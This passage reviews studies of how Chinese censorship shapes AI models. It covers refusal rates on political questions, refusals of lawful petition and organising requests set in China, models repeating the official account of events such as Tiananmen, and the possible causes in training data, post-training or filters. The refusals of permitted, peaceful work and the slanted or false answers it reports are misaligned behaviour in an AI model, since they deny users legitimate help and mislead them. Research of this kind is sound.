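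Yang and Roberts also used each embedding to build classifiers that judged whether a news headline was positive or negative, training them on the same hand-labelled examples. The best classifiers were about equally accurate overall, at 82.8% with Baidu Baike and 81.6% with Wikipedia. But those built on Baidu Baike tended to rate headlines about freedom, democracy and protest more negatively than those built on Wikipedia, and headlines about figures the Party praises more positively, which an overall accuracy score would not show. The differences were generally smaller with the most accurate type of classifier, so a stronger model may depend less on its embedding.

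The researchers say they can't separate censorship from other differences between the encyclopedias. The censorship also adds material as well as removing it, because the rule about citing government media puts the official view on sensitive pages.

### Refusals and false answers

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. The questions covered events that China had censored on social media, cases from Human Rights Watch reports, and subjects of blocked Wikipedia pages. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

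The gap was much smaller on the 30 least sensitive questions, so the Chinese models weren't just weaker or more cautious in general. ChatGLM refused least, and its version was the only Chinese one released before the Interim Measures took effect. This is consistent with the law causing the refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain why it refused less.

Some Chinese models also gave more false answers. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models tested. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were within the American range. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Rathi and Radford's models, which were trained without medical text, produced similarly fluent nonsense about botulism. Pan and Xu accept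 that a lack of training data could cause such errors. Their count of refusals is also ambiguous, because it includes short replies containing "I do not know", which a model may give because it lacks the information.

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) found far fewer refusals in a broader study, *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*. They asked 14 models from several countries to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. Only 3.3% of about 156,000 replies were refusals, presumably because most of the people aren't controversial. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused most often when asked about Chinese figures, and two Russian models when asked about Russians. But Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries, so a model can avoid its home country's politics even without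 a censorship law like China's.

Noels and colleagues also counted an omission whenever a model left out praise or an accusation that at least 80% of the models mentioned. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to describe Chinese figures but had a high rate of omissions. This evidence is weak, because in the test on serious crimes the models reached 80% agreement for only 9 of the 57 Chinese figures. Most of the models were also Western, which could make a different but reasonable emphasis look like an omission, and Wenxiaoyan's answers were shorter than average.

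### The same request about different places

Comparisons between Chinese and American models can't control for every difference besides censorship rules. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead compared how models responded to matched requests. They wrote 216 political requests, all for help with lawful and peaceful activities, in sets that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. When asked to help organise a petition, for example, the Chinese model Kimi gave practical advice for a Canadian city but refused for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

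Four American models showed the same pattern more weakly, refusing 22.9% of the requests about China and none about the foreign democracy. This may be because answering could endanger users in China, though the study didn't test this. The gap between the two refusal rates was about 39 percentage points larger for the Chinese models, a difference that general caution about China can't explain.

The Chinese models also refused more often when a request involved organising people: they refused 32.6% of requests to express an opinion and 59.7% of requests to help mobilise others. Refusals rose even when the request supported the government, from 23.6% to 53.7%. Liu and colleagues connect this to earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerate much criticism but suppress posts that could mobilise people. The models were less selective than the censors, since they also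 refused 41.7% of requests to criticise a government without organising anyone.

Missing data probably does not explain most of these refusals. A petition in Beijing takes much the same writing skill as one in Atlanta, and the models showed that skill when the request concerned a foreign place. They could also recognise what they refused. Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. Three of the four always complied, and they correctly labelled political criticism as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify some of the requests about organising in China. In the toxicity experiments, by contrast, models trained on less abuse were worse at identifying it.

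The study gives much weaker evidence that Chinese models single out politics in general. The refusal rate for political requests minus the rate for equally harmful non-political ones was 18.4 points higher for the Chinese models than for the American models, but a difference that large could easily be chance (*p* = 0.24). The difference disappeared when the team left out two of the American models.

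### Answers that adopt the official account

A model can also answer a sensitive question by repeating the government's version of events. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested for this in models that can read images. They showed the models 200 pictures on topics such as Tibet, Xinjiang and the 2019 Hong Kong protests, as well as altered versions of some iconic images. They also asked questions that named a subject without showing it. Seven Chinese and two other open-weight models gave 21,708 answers. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.7, marked whether each answer advanced the official account, for example by describing the tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 as a military parade.

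| Models | Prompt language | Official account | Refusals | Missing or wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Chinese | 18.7% | 4.1% | 84.0% |
| Chinese | English | 7.1% | 5.2% | 82.8% |
| Other | Chinese | 6.4% | 1.0% | 92.0% |
| Other | English | 1.6% | 3.6% | 86.5% |

The last column shows that the non-Chinese models left out expected facts or got them wrong even more often than the Chinese ones, mostly because the usual prompt only asked for a description of the picture. An omission is therefore not necessarily censorship.

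The difference between Chinese and other models is also uncertain. Overall, the Chinese models gave the official account 3.2 times as often as the others when Claude judged the answers, but only 1.6 times as often when GPT-5.5 did. The comparison included only two non-Chinese models, and the difference wasn't statistically significant at the level of whole models. Human experts often disagreed about which answers were slanted.

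Across four generations of Qwen models, the share of answers giving the official account rose from 4.8% to 33.0%, while refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%. Yang and colleagues point out that users notice a refusal but may not notice a slanted answer. The newer models also differ in size and design, and their typical answers are about four times as long, which leaves more room for a slanted phrase. They may also recognise more of the people and events, and a model must recognise a subject before it can give the official account of it. Across all nine models, 36.5% of answers gave the official account when the researchers named a subject, compared with 9.8% when they showed a picture of the same subject.

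### Separating the possible causes

Suppose a Chinese chatbot won't discuss a protest. The training data may have contained nothing about it, post-training may have taught the model to avoid it, or separate software may be blocking the answer. Testing the same model at different stages would help to separate these causes:

| Cause | Base model | Downloaded assistant | Company's online service |
|---|---|---|---|
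| Missing training data | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | Doesn't know |
| Post-training | Knows | Avoids the subject | Avoids the subject |
| Output filter | Knows | Answers | Blocks the answer |

None of the four studies of deployed models took the first step, which is to compare the base model with the finished assistant. The nearest evidence comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 2 on articles from Chinese state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in nearly 80% of comparisons in Chinese. Training text alone can therefore shift a model's political answers. But the experiment added slanted text and removed nothing, so it doesn't show what happens when critical text is missing.

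Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, matched state-coordinated media. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. If a developer removes articles critical of the government, official ones will make up a larger share of what remains.

Comparing a model's downloaded weights with the company's online service can reveal an output filter. Yang and colleagues cite *R1dacted*, an earlier study that found censorship in DeepSeek-R1's weights as well as in its online service. A filter therefore can't be the only cause, but the censorship could come from either pretraining or post-training. Reviewing earlier research in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) reports that models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers also become censored. A model can therefore pick up censorship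 in later training, even if its own pretraining data was complete.

Liu and colleagues also found that two small open-weight models refused, on average, 36.8% of requests about China and 22.2% of requests about other places. This is weak evidence about the weights of Chinese models, because one of the two is Meta's Llama and the table doesn't give separate figures for each model.

When a model's weights aren't available, the form of a refusal gives some clues about where it comes from. Noels and colleagues assume that error messages and identical canned replies come from a filter, while refusals in varied wording come from the model's own training. They found error messages from DeepSeek and Gemini, canned replies from the two Russian models and occasionally Wenxiaoyan, and varied refusals from every model. Gemini refused more with its default filters on than with most of them off, as expected,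 but the two tests used different versions of the model. Some of the varied refusals were only statements that the model didn't know the person.

The third comparison is between languages. If censored Chinese text were the main cause, a model should avoid a subject more in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese for every model they could compare, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. They conclude that training data can't explain the whole gap.

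This test is imperfect because a model can use facts it learned in one language to answer in another, and a developer may post-train it differently in each. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the effect of naming China was about 62 points in English and about 20 in Chinese, the reverse of what you would expect from a shortage of Chinese text. The models gave vague or redirecting replies 23% of the time in Chinese and 2% in English, but counting these as refusals didn't eliminate the difference between languages.

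Ko found a similar reversal on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. An answer had to acknowledge that sovereignty to pass, and DeepSeek's chat model passed 5 of 10 questions in Chinese and 1 of 10 in English. Ko suggests that Chinese developers are deliberately targeting foreign readers, but ten questions are too few to support that. Ko is also a member of Taiwan's parliament and did most of the scoring. The Chinese questions used the traditional characters common in Taiwan, so the models may have drawn on Taiwanese text.

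Comparing answers to the same question in simplified and traditional Chinese characters could be a better test. The language stays the same, but mainland China uses simplified characters, so the training text in each script has had different exposure to censorship. Noels and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when asked in simplified characters but not in traditional ones. Those models aren't built to comply with Chinese law, so their training data is the most likely cause.

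### Moral values closer to American ones

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that Chinese models' answers to moral surveys were no closer to Chinese people's answers than American models' were. This suggests that political exclusion doesn't change a model's values more generally. They gave ten Chinese and ten American models two surveys and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. One survey had 36 statements on concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. The other asked how justifiable 19 actions are, including divorce, euthanasia and the death penalty.

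The researchers adjusted for how high each person or model tended to rate everything, then measured how similar the patterns of answers were on a scale from −1 to 1. On both surveys, all the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the survey about actions, their average similarity was 0.30 higher with Americans than with Chinese people, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. On the other survey, a model's country of origin made no detectable difference. Asking in Chinese or telling the model that it was Chinese changed the results only slightly.

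The first survey doesn't separate the two populations well, because even the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. The models' answers leaned further towards the Americans' than the average Chinese answers did, so the survey's weakness doesn't fully explain the result. The second survey separates the two populations better.

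Haslett and colleagues left out questions about political regimes because the survey had no answers to them from Chinese participants. Their results are therefore compatible with the studies of refusals. A Chinese model can refuse to help with a petition in Beijing and still rate divorce much as an American would. The models may share a lot of training text on everyday morality, and developers can change a model's values in post-training. Chinese censorship rules seem to have had little effect on how models answer moral questions that the Party has no particular reason to control. However, a small effect would be hard to detect without a version of each model trained on uncensored text.
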